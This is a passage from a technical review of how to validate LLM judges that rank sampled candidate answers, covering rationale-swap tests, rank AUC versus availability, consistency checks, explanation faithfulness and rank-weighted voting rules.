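The fall to 0.568 when answers moved is better evidence that a mismatch disrupts the judge's ranking, but interpreting it depends on what the judge saw and how the researchers scored the judge. The paper doesn't make clear whether the "moved" versions showed both parts of each candidate or only the part that moved.

If the judge saw only the moved answers, listed under new identifiers, there was no mismatch for it to detect. If correctness stayed with the original candidate, the formula predicts a score of 0.478 when every answer moves and 0.5 under a random shuffle. If correctness moved with the answer, the score should have stayed near 0.654. The observed 0.568 is far from all three predictions.

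The judge more likely saw both parts. A figure caption supports this by describing the displayed text as the same across conditions, although that can't be literally true of the single-part versions. If the judge did see both parts, moving answers and moving rationales produce the same kind of pool, with most rationales beside another candidate's conclusion, and the two versions differ mainly in scoring. If each candidate keeps its original correctness label, the label stays with the displayed answer when the rationales move and with the rationale when the answers move. So 0.482 measures how well the ranking followed the correct answers on display, and 0.568 measures how well it followed the rationales written for correct answers.

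If correctness had followed the displayed answer in both versions, the two scores should have been about equal. They differ by 0.086, much more than the margin of roughly 0.035 on the published difference for rationales.

On this reading, a judge that ignored the conclusions would have kept its 0.655 when the answers moved, because each rationale kept its own correctness label. It scored 0.568 instead, so the foreign conclusions did affect it. There are two ways that could happen:

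- The judge gives separate credit to the answer and the rationale without comparing them, so a popular or believable answer takes its credit along when it moves.
- The judge reacts to the clash itself, by marking down the candidate or by ranking less reliably when the two parts conflict.

Some more arithmetic helps to choose between them. With both parts in place, rank AUC was 0.184 above chance. Suppose the answers contribute *a* to this and the rationales contribute *r*, so that *a* + *r* = 0.184. As before, moving one part reverses its contribution and shrinks it to a seventh:

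rank AUC with answers moved = 0.5 + *r* − *a*/7

rank AUC with rationales moved = 0.5 + *a* − *r*/7

Together, the two scores should therefore exceed chance by 6/7 of 0.184, or about 0.158, and by the full 0.184 under a random shuffle. In the experiment, one score was 0.068 above chance and the other was 0.018 below it, for a total of 0.050.

No division of the credit between rationales and answers removes this shortfall. If the answers contribute almost nothing, which would explain the score of 0.482 with moved rationales, the score with moved answers should be about 0.68. If the two contribute equally, both scores should be about 0.58, which is near the actual score with moved answers but far above the one with moved rationales.

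Contributions to a ranking don't add up this neatly, and the paper gives no confidence interval for the combined figure. Still, the gap is large enough that mismatches probably did make the judge worse at ranking. Ji and colleagues' conclusion may therefore be right, even though the contrast they stress most, 0.173, doesn't establish it. The figures don't show whether the judge recognised mismatched candidates and marked them down, or just ranked less well when its material was contradictory.

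### Explanations borrowed from another question

The evidence is clearer that judges react to obvious mismatches. In one control condition of JUPE, the image benchmark described earlier, Cai and colleagues paired each answer with reasoning written for a different question in the same field. For example, an answer about which country had the second-lowest income on a chart might come with an explanation of disease rates on another chart.

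All 14 judges became more inclined to reject. Compared with judging with no explanation, they rejected 74.5 percent of wrong answers, up from 42.4 percent, and 54.0 percent of correct answers, up from 23.3 percent. The mean criterion rose by 0.95 (95 percent confidence interval 0.87 to 1.07). The increase was smallest for Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.38) and largest for Qwen3-VL-32B (1.79), which ended up rejecting 83 percent of the correct answers.

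Poor writing doesn't explain the judges' reaction to the borrowed explanations. People who rated a sample of the explanations from 1 to 5 gave the borrowed ones 4.08 for readability, not far below the 4.81 for explanations written for the displayed answer. For how well the text read as reasoning for that answer, the scores were 1.88 and 4.67. The judges, like the raters, seem to have noticed that the borrowed explanations were irrelevant to the answer.

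They did not become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Mean discriminability rose by 0.05, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.25. One would expect this from a pure consistency check, since an irrelevant explanation is equally irrelevant to a right answer and a wrong one.

The control has two limits as a guide to rankings. First, a borrowed explanation is about another question, so a judge can reject it on its subject matter without following the argument. In a pool, every rationale is about the same question, so the mismatch is much subtler, and a judge has to work out that "400 does not divide 1900" argues against 29 days. Second, if every candidate is mismatched and a judge deducts the same number of points from each, the ranking doesn't change. A test that moves all the rationales at once can therefore hide the reaction that Cai and colleagues found. Moving only two of them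 leaves consistent candidates in the pool for comparison.

### Controls for style, damage and order

When a rationale is moved from one candidate to another, a judge's ranking can follow it for reasons unrelated to its argument. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, studied a related problem in models that write a rationale and then a claim that a program can check. They trained a classifier to predict the program's verdict from the model's internal states while it processed the rationale. They then swapped the rationale and recorded whether the prediction changed to match, but they caution that the result of such a swap may come from fixed patterns of wording. Similarly, if a generator writes short, confident rationales when it is right and long, hesitant ones when it is wrong, a judge's ranking can follow the style of the moved rationale even if the judge never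 checks the steps.

One of their results also shows that a system can reach the right claim while its processing of the rationale carries almost no information about that claim, so checking for correct output can't replace swapping the rationale. In a synthetic task, a model without their extra training made every claim correctly, but the classifier's prediction followed a swapped rationale only about 6 percent of the time. The figure was 100 percent in some of the models they had trained to connect the rationale to the claim.

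They also ran two controls that should fail. In a theorem-proving task, the classifier predicted the verdict perfectly from the rationale. It was right 52 percent of the time when it read the wrong stretch of text, and 41 percent when it was trained on random labels. If either control had scored well, the perfect score would have been much weaker evidence. A reassignment test needs the same kind of control, one that moves the text but keeps each rationale consistent with its conclusion.

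Another possible control is a *corrupted rationale*, modelled on their theorem data. The false proofs in that data are true proofs with a small change, such as an unsuitable lemma, an undefined variable or a missing last line, and a theorem prover judged the proofs. For the February question, an experimenter could change "400 does not divide 1900" to "400 divides 1900" and keep conclusion A. The length, style and subject stay almost the same, but the argument now supports B.

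This test needs a harmless edit of the same size for comparison, such as replacing "does not divide" with "is not a divisor of". Tu and colleagues found that irrelevant but true sentences alone could sharply lower a judge's acceptance of an answer. Without this comparison, an experimenter might conclude that the judge follows the argument when it only ranks any edited text lower.

The order in which candidates are listed can also distort the ranking. In *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to write a rationale and then choose and rank ten of 30 short videos for a user. When prompts listed the videos only as codes, an 8-billion-parameter model returned the first ten in the order shown for 20.5 percent of users, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model did so for 42.3 percent. With readable captions, the rates were 2.3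 and 20.0 percent. Neither model had yet been trained for the task.

A judge that copies the order in which it was shown the answers would pass Ji and colleagues' check that every identifier appears exactly once. It would also give the same ranking when the rationales are moved, so a careless experimenter would conclude that the pairing doesn't matter. The DeepSeek judge ranked well above chance in the untouched pools, so it can't have been copying the order most of the time, but a weaker judge might. When Tang and colleagues later had a stronger model compare pairs of rationales, they showed it each pair in both orders and counted a verdict only when it was the same both times.

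### A better reassignment test

A more informative test would move two rationales at a time, chosen by their conclusions. The program can run this test on labelled pools as follows.

1. Choose pools in which at least two candidates share a conclusion and the wrong candidates give at least two different answers. Confirm what each rationale argues for with an extractor, and leave out pools with candidates whose two parts already disagree. Delete any sentence that states the answer, so that the judge can't find a mismatch just by comparing letters.
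2. Show the judge each conclusion and rationale in separate fields, in every version. Have it rank the untouched pool twice, in different random orders. Any effect of moving rationales has to be larger than the difference between these two rankings.
3. Swap the rationales of two candidates with the same conclusion, such as the argument about 400 and the one about years ending in two zeros. Both still argue for A. The pool contains exactly the same pairs as before under exchanged identifiers, so a change in how the judge ranks the arguments must come from position, identifiers or chance.
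4. Swap the rationales of two wrong candidates with different conclusions. If a sixth candidate claimed that February 1900 had 30 days, its rationale could change places with one arguing for 29. Both candidates become inconsistent, but both are wrong before and after the swap, whichever part the scoring follows.
5. Swap the rationales of a correct candidate and a wrong one, and leave the rest of the pool alone.
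6. Score each ranking once by the displayed answers and once by the conclusions that the rationales argue for. Record separately how far the two swapped candidates rose or fell relative to the others.

The existing experiment does not swap rationales between two wrong candidates. This swap would create mismatches between rationale and answer without transferring any score between correct and wrong candidates. Rank AUC should therefore stay the same if the judge follows only rationales or only answers. If the judge marks down mismatches, the two candidates will rank lower and rank AUC will rise.

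The table shows what three simple judges would do. The percentages for the first two are examples based on the single-part scores from Ji and colleagues, and the last row assumes a pool of two correct and six wrong candidates.

| Judge | Rank AUC after swapping two wrong candidates | Correct and wrong swapped: correct displayed answer ranks higher | Correct and wrong swapped: rationale for the correct answer ranks higher |
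|---|---|---|---|
| Follows only the rationales | unchanged | 34.5% | 65.5% |
| Follows only the displayed answers | unchanged | 65.4% | 34.6% |
| Checks only consistency | rises from 0.50 to 0.67 | 50% | 50% |

These predictions differ much more than those for moving all eight rationales. In that case, a judge that follows only rationales drops to 0.478, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. When only two candidates swap, the same judge prefers the wrong displayed answer about two times in three. A real judge will probably fall between the rows, and the two scores together show which part it relies on more.

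If the untouched candidates also change places after a swap, more than they do from reordering alone, the mismatch has disrupted the judge's ranking of the whole pool. This comparison would help distinguish a judge that detects a bad candidate from one that merely gets confused, which the 0.568 figure cannot do.

The test needs a fair number of pools. With 713 pools, the interval around the published difference for rationales extended about 0.035 in each direction. Narrowing a similar interval to 0.02 in each direction would take roughly 2,100 pools, about three times as many. The test should compare versions of the same pool, and if a question supplies several pools, the resampling for the interval should keep them together.

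Showing the judge each candidate's conclusion protects against recording errors only if the judge reliably marks down candidates whose conclusions don't match their rationales. If the test shows that the judge ignores the conclusions, the program has to catch those errors before judging begins.

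## Measuring how well the ranking tracks correctness

A judge can match every rationale to its conclusion and still rank the candidates badly. The only direct way to measure how often this happens is to test the judge on labelled questions. It is harder to decide how far the result applies to questions without an answer key.

### Validating a judge on a labelled sample

The labelled questions should resemble those the finished system will receive, and the candidates should come from its generator at its usual settings. For each pool, the program records the rank AUC, whether the first-ranked candidate was correct, and how many candidates were correct. Evaluators can use that count to examine pools with few correct candidates separately, because an overall average can hide their results.

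Anyone who compares several prompts or judges needs two labelled samples, one for choosing among them and one for measuring how well the chosen one performs. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) compared the preferences of twelve judges between pairs of responses with human preferences, using three versions of the prompt, in seven languages and on five criteria such as relevance and truthfulness. The same judge came first under all three prompts in only 4 of the 35 combinations of language and criterion. A judge that wins with one prompt on one sample may therefore owe part of its lead to luck, and its score on that sample will tend to be too high.

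The sample also has to be large enough. If the judge's first choice is right about 70 percent of the time, the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 9 points in each direction with 100 questions, 4.5 with 400 and 3 with 1,000. Reporting on subgroups requires a larger sample, because each subgroup contains only some of the questions. If correct candidates are rare in 80 of 400 questions, the interval for those 80 extends about 10 points in each direction. Drawing several pools of candidates from each question narrows the interval less than the number of pools suggests, because the pools share the same question and often the same candidates.

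### The availability curve

Ji and colleagues measured a judge in this way on 15,336 questions from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, the medical benchmark MedXpertQA, and MuSR, which sets reasoning problems in stories such as murder mysteries. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the candidates and then ranked them, seeing their rationales but not their conclusions. For each question, the program drew as many as five pools of eight from the stored candidates. Of these pools, 67,163 contained both correct and wrong candidates, which gave 823,988 pairs to score.

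The researchers wanted to know how the judge's ranking depended on availability, the share of a question's collected candidates that are correct. They grouped the questions by availability in steps of two percentage points, calculated the rank AUC over all the pairs in each group, and fitted this curve:

AUC(p) = 0.5 + A × sigmoid{β [logit(p) − logit(m)]}

Here p is availability, logit(p) is log[p/(1 − p)], and sigmoid(x) is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when x is 0. The fit sets three parameters:

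- A is the height of the rise. The curve starts at 0.5 and approaches 0.5 + A when nearly all candidates are correct.
- β is the steepness.
- m is the midpoint, the availability at which the curve has completed half its rise and stands at 0.5 + A/2.

Suppose A is 0.45 and β is 2 (both invented values), and m is 14.7 percent. The curve then gives a rank AUC of about 0.54 at 5 percent availability, 0.73 at 14.7 percent and 0.92 at 40 percent.

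Ji and colleagues found the midpoint of 14.7 percent. The table also gives the midpoints from their other fits. R² is the share of the variation between groups that the curve accounts for, with each group weighted by its number of pairs.

| Pools | Questions | Midpoint | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four benchmarks, composition left to chance | 15,336 | 14.7% | 0.900 |
| The same pools, availability from the first 16 attempts only | 15,336 | 13.6% | 0.927 |
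| Four benchmarks, always two correct and six wrong | 12,184 | 12.2% | 0.887 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 475 | 28.6% | 0.810 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, open answers | 811 | 36.9% | 0.824 |

Questions that lacked correct or wrong candidates got extra attempts, so availability is not simply the chance that one attempt succeeds. The second row tests whether this affected the curve by using only the first 16 attempts. The midpoint moved by about one point, so the extra attempts did not create the curve.

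The curve is least accurate where correct candidates are rarest. In the group with the lowest availability, the observed rank AUC was below 0.5, but the curve cannot go below 0.5 because the fit does not allow A to be negative. Anyone who estimates the judge's reliability from the curve will therefore overestimate it on the hardest questions.

The midpoint is when half the rise in rank AUC is complete, however large the rise is, so it doesn't show when a judge becomes useful. At the same midpoint, a judge with an A of 0.2 has a rank AUC of 0.6, and one with an A of 0.45 has a rank AUC of 0.725.

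When Mimo v2.5 ranked the same DeepSeek candidates, its rank AUC also rose steeply with availability (R² of 0.922 with its optional reasoning off and 0.915 with it on). This suggests that the curve does not arise only because DeepSeek was judging its own work and repeating its own mistakes. The two models may share some mistakes, or the questions that DeepSeek rarely answers correctly may be hard for Mimo too.

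### Two correct and six wrong

Availability, the share of sampled rationales that are correct, also affects what the judge sees in a randomly drawn pool. At 10 percent, a pool of eight usually contains one correct rationale or none. At 60 percent, it contains about five, and a judge could do better just because those five reach the same answer.

The pools with two correct and six wrong candidates remove this cue because the mix is the same for every question. The judge still did much better on questions where correct candidates were common in the full collection, so the cause must lie in the questions or in the text of the candidates. Ji and colleagues conclude that when a question has few correct candidates, its correct and wrong rationales also tend to be harder to tell apart.

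This result seems to reflect the difficulty of the question. If the generator almost always treats every fourth year as a leap year, a judge comparing two rationales about the year 1900 may make the same mistake. If the generator gets the rule right half the time, a judge of similar ability has a better chance of spotting the error in the other half. On this reading, availability indicates how hard the question is for this kind of model, and adding correct candidates to the pool by hand would not make the judge better at recognising them.

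The control fixes the number of wrong candidates but not how many different answers they give. The six wrong candidates may all give the same answer on one question and four different answers on another. If wrong candidates agree more often at low availability, the judge may be following that agreement, which it can infer from the rationales even when the conclusions are hidden. Holding the number of different wrong answers constant as well would separate the two explanations.

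The drop in the midpoint from 14.7 to 12.2 percent is harder to interpret because the two sets of questions differ. The control includes only questions for which the researchers could collect two correct and six wrong candidates.

### Benchmarks and generators

Of the 823,988 pairs, 645,441 (78 percent) came from MMLU-Pro, so the main curve mostly reflects that benchmark. On MMLU-Pro alone, the DeepSeek judge had a rank AUC of 0.907 and a midpoint of 13.8 percent, compared with 0.836 and 29.8 percent on GPQA.

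The number of answer options may explain part of this difference, though Ji and colleagues do not discuss it. Blind guessing is right about 10 percent of the time on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, and 25 percent of the time on GPQA, which has four. Both midpoints are four or five percentage points above the guessing rate, so the judge's ranking may start to improve where the generator starts to do better than guessing. But the open-answer part of Humanity's Last Exam doesn't fit this explanation, because its midpoint is the highest in the table even though a blind guess there is almost never right.

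A model also labelled those open answers, by comparing each one with the reference. One of the researchers checked a sample and agreed with the model's label on 120 of 124 answers. That is good agreement, but the labelling model was DeepSeek again, and any wrong labels make the difference between correct and wrong candidates less clear.

Differences between benchmarks can be much larger than this. With the same generator and two correct and six wrong candidates in every pool, the DeepSeek judge had a rank AUC of 0.858 on MMLU-Pro and 0.557 on MuSR. Its ranking on MuSR's story problems was only slightly better than a random order. A builder who validated this judge only on exam questions would not see how much worse it ranks answers about long narratives.

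Changing the generator's reasoning setting changed how rank AUC varied with availability, even though the mean stayed the same. Mimo v2.5 answered 12,477 questions twice, first with its optional reasoning off and then at a medium setting, and DeepSeek ranked both sets of candidates. Mean rank AUC was 0.8493 for both. Rank AUC rose steeply with availability when reasoning was on (R² of 0.928, midpoint of 19.0 percent), but the curve was almost flat when reasoning was off (R² of 0.022).

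Two hypothetical judges show how this can happen. One has a rank AUC of 0.85 on every question. The other has 0.55 on the hardest fifth and 0.925 on the rest, which also averages 0.85. The low R² for Mimo without reasoning therefore means only that availability did not predict where the judge would do well, not that the ranking was poor.

A likely reason is that availability measured different things in the two sets. Without reasoning, Mimo may fail at questions that a reasoning model can answer. Correct candidates are then rare even though the question is easy for the judge, which did reason. With reasoning on, Mimo fails mainly at questions that are hard for reasoning models in general, including the judge. This explanation fits MMLU-Pro, where DeepSeek's rank AUC on the candidates written without reasoning was 0.896 and hardly depended on availability. On GPQA, which is harder, the AUC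 did depend on availability (R² of 0.687), even though the same generator wrote those candidates, also without reasoning.

A user still can't look up how reliable the judge is on a new question, because calculating availability requires the labels. In the earlier pool about February 1900, three candidates answered B and two answered A. Someone without the key can see the split but can't tell whether availability is 60 percent, 40 percent or zero. The share of the most common answer is a poor substitute, since it is highest both when nearly every candidate is right and when nearly every candidate makes the same mistake. A labelled sample can show how availability usually varies for a kind of question, which gives a rough idea of how often the judge will be given questions it does badly on.

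### High scores and wrong first choices

The two rankings compared earlier had the same rank AUC but different first choices. A ranking with a higher rank AUC can even have a worse first choice. Suppose a judge ranks six candidates in this order: wrong, correct, correct, wrong, wrong, wrong. Each correct candidate ranks above three of the four wrong ones, so six of the eight pairs are in the right order and the rank AUC is 0.75, even though the first choice is wrong. The order correct, wrong, wrong, wrong, correct, wrong puts a correct candidate first but has a lower rank AUC of 5/8, or about 0.63.

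A judge can have a high rank AUC and never choose a correct answer. For example, if each pool of eight candidates contains one correct answer and the judge always ranks it second, the rank AUC is 6/7, or about 0.86.

Averaging over pairs can also hide failures because it gives more weight to evenly divided pools. A pool with four correct and four wrong candidates contributes 16 pairs, more than twice the 7 from a pool with one correct and seven wrong, although a judge is usually needed more in the second pool.

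Measures that compare answers to different questions are even more misleading. Landesberg tested one on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 scored four responses to each prompt from 0 to 100, and Landesberg correlated its scores with reference scores for response quality. The correlation over all responses was 0.47, which many teams would accept. It fell to 0.27 after he subtracted each prompt's average from both sets of scores, leaving only the differences between responses to the same prompt.

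The published figures show that those differences contributed little to the 0.47. Differences between prompts made up 74 percent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 percent of the variance in the reference scores, leaving 26 and 19 percent within prompts. The within-prompt part of the overall correlation is therefore 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or about 0.06. The other 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts had better responses on average. If the judge's scores had been shuffled at random among the responses to each prompt, the correlation would still have been about 0.41.

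To measure the effect on actual choices, Landesberg calculated *recovery*:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best responses − quality of random picks)

GPT-5's recovery was 21.0 percent, so picking the response it scored highest captured about a fifth of the possible gain over picking at random. It picked the best of the four responses 31.6 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for random choice.

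Ties caused much of the loss, as in the earlier example of four equal scores. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and it gave two similar responses to the same prompt the same score about 67 percent of the time. When Landesberg showed the same judge two responses together and asked which was better, ties fell from 59.8 to 3.9 percent on 7,000 pairs, and recovery rose from 21.1 to 61.2 percent. Some pairs had tied when scored separately even though one response was better according to the reference. When the judge compared these directly, it nearly always picked one and was right 78.5 percent of the time, so it could evidently tell many of them apart despite having scored them equally.

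The improvement may be smaller in practice. Five hundred of the pairs included a deliberately bad response, which is easy to spot, and choosing between two responses is easier than choosing among four. Landesberg found that the gains did not always carry over to choosing among four when he limited the number of judge calls.

Rank AUC avoids the problem of averages across prompts too. Ranking a whole pool in one call, as in the study by Ji and colleagues, also rules out ties. But a judge that must rank every candidate will order even those it can't tell apart, and the program can't distinguish those positions from the ones based on a real difference.

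### From one rival to several

A judge validated on pairs has a harder task when it must choose from a larger pool. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied judges of research agents, systems that search for sources and write long reports. The researchers copied records of an agent's work and inserted a single flaw into each copy, such as a claim that the evidence did not support. A judge succeeded if it scored the original higher than the flawed copy.

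No judge did well. The highest accuracies were 45.7 percent for reasoning flaws, 54.5 percent for tool-use flaws and 47.5 percent for flaws in the final report. Ties counted as failures, so an accuracy below 50 percent doesn't mean that a judge did worse than a coin toss. Qwen3-32B scored zero on reasoning flaws, which would be very unlikely unless nearly all its scores were ties.

The researchers then had the judges pick the original from a group that also held four to seven flawed versions. Accuracy fell, most of all when the judges compared long records of the agent's steps. It fell less for finished reports, perhaps because they are shorter and easier to compare.

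They conclude that the scores are less reliable for choosing from a group than for comparing two answers. Some of the drop would occur even if the judge worked equally well in both cases, because the original now has to beat every rival. If it beat each one 80 percent of the time and the comparisons were independent, it would beat all four rivals in a group 41 percent of the time and all seven in a larger group 21 percent of the time. The real drop should be smaller, because a high score for the original helps it against all its rivals at once. Accuracy on pairs still can't substitute for accuracy on a pool, so the validation should use pools as large as those in the finished system.

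### Checks that need no labels

Some checks work even on questions without an answer key. The program can send the same pool to the judge again, change the order of the candidates, or use several different judges. These checks show whether the ranking is stable, but a stable ranking can still be wrong.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built entirely from such consistency checks. Each of its 650 questions has six answers, and the judge compares every pair twice, once in each order. One score is the share of pairs for which the verdict changes with the order. The other is the number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking. For example, a judge contradicts itself if it prefers the first answer to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. In the harder version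 of the test, one model wrote all six answers, much as in a pool of sampled candidates. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave inconsistent verdicts in nearly a quarter of these cases.

Inconsistency sets an upper limit on a judge's accuracy. If one answer in a pair is right and the other wrong, a judge that picks whichever it reads first will be right in one order and wrong in the other. A judge that does this on 20 percent of such pairs can be right at most 90 percent of the time over both orders. The lower limit, 10 percent, is too low to be useful, because the judge could pick the wrong answer in both orders on all the remaining pairs.

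A judge that treats every fourth year as a leap year would pass these checks. It would rank answers of 29 days above answers of 28 days on every call, whatever order they appeared in, and its verdicts would fit a single ranking.

Stable judges tend to be better judges. Across 13 models, the consistency scores of Feng and colleagues had rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.89 with results on two labelled benchmarks. The test is therefore useful for deciding which judges to try first, but it can't show whether a given judge has ranked a given pool correctly. The more stable of two judges also isn't always the better one. When Mikhailov and colleagues swapped the order of the responses in each pair, their twelve judges kept an average of 64.8 percent of their verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4 kept 87.4 percent and Qwen3-32B kept 68.1 percent, but Qwen3-32B agreed slightly better with the human preferences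 (a score of 46.5 out of 100, compared with 44.3).

Agreement between different judges is stronger evidence only if their mistakes are independent. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) lists reasons why they may not be: the models may have learned from much of the same text, and their developers may have trained them towards similar preferences and styles. Several judges can then agree on a wrong answer for the same faulty reason.

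Mikhailov and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Their five best judges averaged 0.46 with one another but only 0.28 with the human labels. On 8.9 percent of the comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and it differed from the human label. Choosing judges from different companies would not have helped much, since two judges from the same model family agreed barely more often than two from different families.

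Some of these shared errors may be the annotators' mistakes rather than the judges'. Only one annotator labelled each comparison before a review, and in 57 percent of the unanimous errors the judges preferred one response where the annotator had seen a tie. Human verdicts can also be inconsistent. In the test by Feng and colleagues, they changed with the order of the responses on about a third of the difficult pairs.

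Stability can still help a program decide which verdicts a person should check. Ba and colleagues gave each verdict from a panel of judges a risk score that rises when the panel is undecided, when a judge's confidence doesn't fit what the other judges' responses predict, and when changes to the order or the instructions shift the verdict. Calculating the score requires no labels, but the researchers then used labels to test whether it was higher for wrong verdicts.

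On five benchmarks, the panels' majority verdicts were wrong between 19 and 37 percent of the time. The probability that a wrong verdict had a higher risk score than a right one was between 0.63 and 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. On questions from MMLU, an older relative of MMLU-Pro, the panel was wrong 23 percent of the time overall and 6 percent of the time in the half of verdicts with the lowest risk scores. On Chatbot Arena, the figures were 34 and 20 percent. Accepting only the low-risk verdicts would therefore have worked well on MMLU but still left one verdict in five wrong on Chatbot Arena. A builder can't tell which of these cases applies without labels, so anyone who wants to rely on such a score has to validate it on a labelled sample, as they would the judge itself.

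### When the judge's explanation supports a wrong verdict

A judge usually gives reasons for its verdict, and a program can check whether they match the verdict. This check catches some faults, such as praising one candidate and then choosing another, but it reveals little about whether the verdict is right.

Mikhailov and colleagues tested whether judges' explanations match their verdicts, using an entailment model to infer from each explanation which response it favoured. When a verdict disagreed with the human label, the explanation still implied that verdict 65.8 percent of the time. Over all verdicts, the published figures for the twelve judges average about 72 percent. Explanations therefore match wrong verdicts almost as often as they match verdicts overall.

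The entailment model probably understated the problem. When people read a sample of the explanations without seeing the question or the responses, they inferred the judge's verdict from 87 percent of those written for wrong verdicts and the label's verdict from only 2 percent. The entailment model's figures for the same explanations were 70 and 14 percent. A verdict counts as wrong here if it disagreed with a person's preference, which is a looser standard than an answer key.

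The same thing can easily happen with sampled answers. A judge might give first place to the argument that 4 divides 1900 and praise its clear rule. The explanation would then support the ranking, but both would rest on the same mistake.

Asking judges for an explanation did not reliably improve their verdicts. When judges assessed all five criteria in one call, explanations raised their agreement with people by 1.4 points on average. Most of that gain came from three weak judges, which also gave more readable verdicts when they had to explain them. When judges assessed each criterion in a separate call, explanations lowered agreement by 1.5 points.

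A more demanding check compares the judge's reasons with an expert's. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this measure *rationale consistency*, which is unrelated to the rationale-conclusion consistency of a candidate. Experts had recorded their preference between the responses in each pair and their reasons for it, and the researchers used GPT-5 to split those reasons into separate points. Each judge then listed its five main reasons, and another model matched them to the expert's points, using each reason only once. The score is the share of the expert's points matched by the judge's reasons, averaged over all pairs.

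In one pair, the task was to write advertisements of at most 100 characters for an app called Tips. The expert preferred the second response, mainly because the first left out the app's name and exceeded the limit. The models o3 and o3-mini also chose the second response. o3 noticed both faults and matched three of the expert's four points. o3-mini praised the layout, the emoji and a heading that claimed the texts were under 100 characters, and it matched none of the expert's points.

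The same pattern held over the whole test. The two models chose the preferred response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50 percent lower. The best of the 19 models reached only about 0.4. These scores understate the quality of the judges' reasons, because a judge can have valid reasons that the expert left out. The comparison between models is more informative than the scores themselves, and it hardly changed when a different model matched the judges' reasons to the expert's.

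Wang and colleagues also used the measure to train judges, and this produced another kind of mismatch. When the training reward added a score for good reasons to a score for the right verdict, a judge could get some reward for good reasons even if its verdict was wrong. The reasons then contradicted the verdict in 16.5 percent of cases. When the researchers multiplied the two scores, so that good reasons earned nothing without the right verdict, the rate was 0.9 percent.

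This measure needs reference reasons, so it can't check a ranking where labels are missing. On a labelled sample, it can add useful information with little extra work if the builder notes the deciding point for each question. For February 1900, that point is the rule that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. If the judge ranks the right candidate first and its explanation mentions the rule, there is some reason to expect it to rank correctly on a question about 2100 too. If it praises the candidate's clear layout instead, the correct ranking may have been luck.

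## Choosing the selection rule and the number of answers to sample

A labelled sample can show how well a judge ranks candidates, but the program still needs a rule for turning each ranking into one answer. Majority vote ignores the ranking, and first-ranked selection uses only the top candidate. A mixed rule counts every candidate but gives more weight to those the judge ranks higher. A restricted rule reports the majority-vote answer unless an alternative passes a further check.

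### Votes weighted by rank

The mixed rule that Ji and colleagues tested gives each candidate the weight

w = (k − i)^t

Here k is the number of candidates, i is the candidate's rank counted from zero, and t sets the judge's influence. The program adds the weights of the candidates that share an answer and reports the answer with the largest total. At t = 0 every candidate has weight 1, so the rule is a majority vote.

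Take a pool of eight whose answers, in the judge's order, are A, B, A, C, B, B, B, C.

| t | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Reported answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | B |
| 1 | 8 + 6 = 14 | 7 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 16 | 5 + 1 = 6 | B |
| 2 | 64 + 36 = 100 | 49 + 16 + 9 + 4 = 78 | 25 + 1 = 26 | A |

At t = 5, the judge's first choice always wins in a pool of eight, because its weight (32,768) exceeds the combined weight of the other seven (29,008). At t = 4, a first-ranked candidate that no other candidate agrees with can still lose, but only if the second-, third- and fourth-ranked candidates all give the same answer. At t = 2, it loses if just the second- and third-ranked candidates agree. If seven candidates agree and the judge ranks the remaining one first, first-ranked selection reports that one candidate's answer, while every whole-number value of t from 0 to 4 reports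 the answer of the seven.

An exponent chosen for one pool size doesn't carry over to another. With 16 candidates and t = 5, the first candidate has a weight of about 1.05 million and the other fifteen have a combined weight of about 2.30 million, so they can outvote the judge's first choice. With two candidates, any t above zero gives the same result as selecting the first-ranked candidate.

### The rules compared on the same pools

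Ji and colleagues applied these rules to 81,390 stored pools of eight candidates, from 16,278 questions in five benchmarks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had already written and ranked the candidates. They made no new model calls, so only the selection rule differed.

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge's ranks shuffled at random | 42.47% |
| One candidate drawn at random | 42.53% |
| Majority vote | 63.82% |
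| First-ranked selection | 69.04% |
| Mixed rule, t = 2 to 4 | 70.82–70.95% |

Shuffling the ranks reduced accuracy to that of a random draw, so the 5.22-point lead of first-ranked selection over the vote comes from the judge's ranking. The mixed rule added almost two more points, probably because it stops the judge from overturning a large majority with a single bad first choice. In the combined results, its setting hardly mattered between 2 and 4, but the best setting varied between benchmarks. When Mimo v2.5 wrote the candidates without reasoning, giving the judge more influence helped most.

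First-ranked selection beat the vote overall, but it did 3.22 points worse on questions where more than 62.5 percent of the collected candidates, but not all of them, were correct. By subtraction, there were about 3,200 such questions, or a fifth of the total. The vote was already reliable on these questions, so many of the judge's departures from it were mistakes. First-ranked selection did 7.87 points better than the vote on questions where between 12.5 and 62.5 percent of the candidates were correct.

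It also gained 6.02 points over the vote where fewer than 12.5 percent of candidates were correct, even though the judge ranked worse than chance when correct candidates were rarest. The vote is nearly always wrong on such questions, while a random draw is right up to one time in eight, so drawing at random could produce much of the same gain. This gain is therefore weak evidence that the judge recognised correct answers.

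The gain also depended on the benchmark, at 4.3 points on MMLU-Pro and 10.6 on the story problems in MuSR. This judge had ranked MuSR answers only slightly better than chance in pools of two correct and six wrong candidates, but a judge that ranks poorly can still add a lot if the vote does worse.

### How many answers to sample

The judge's advantage over the vote disappeared with larger pools of candidate answers. Ji and colleagues compared the judge's top-ranked answer with the vote's choice on up to 11,241 questions, with 2 to 16 candidates for each.

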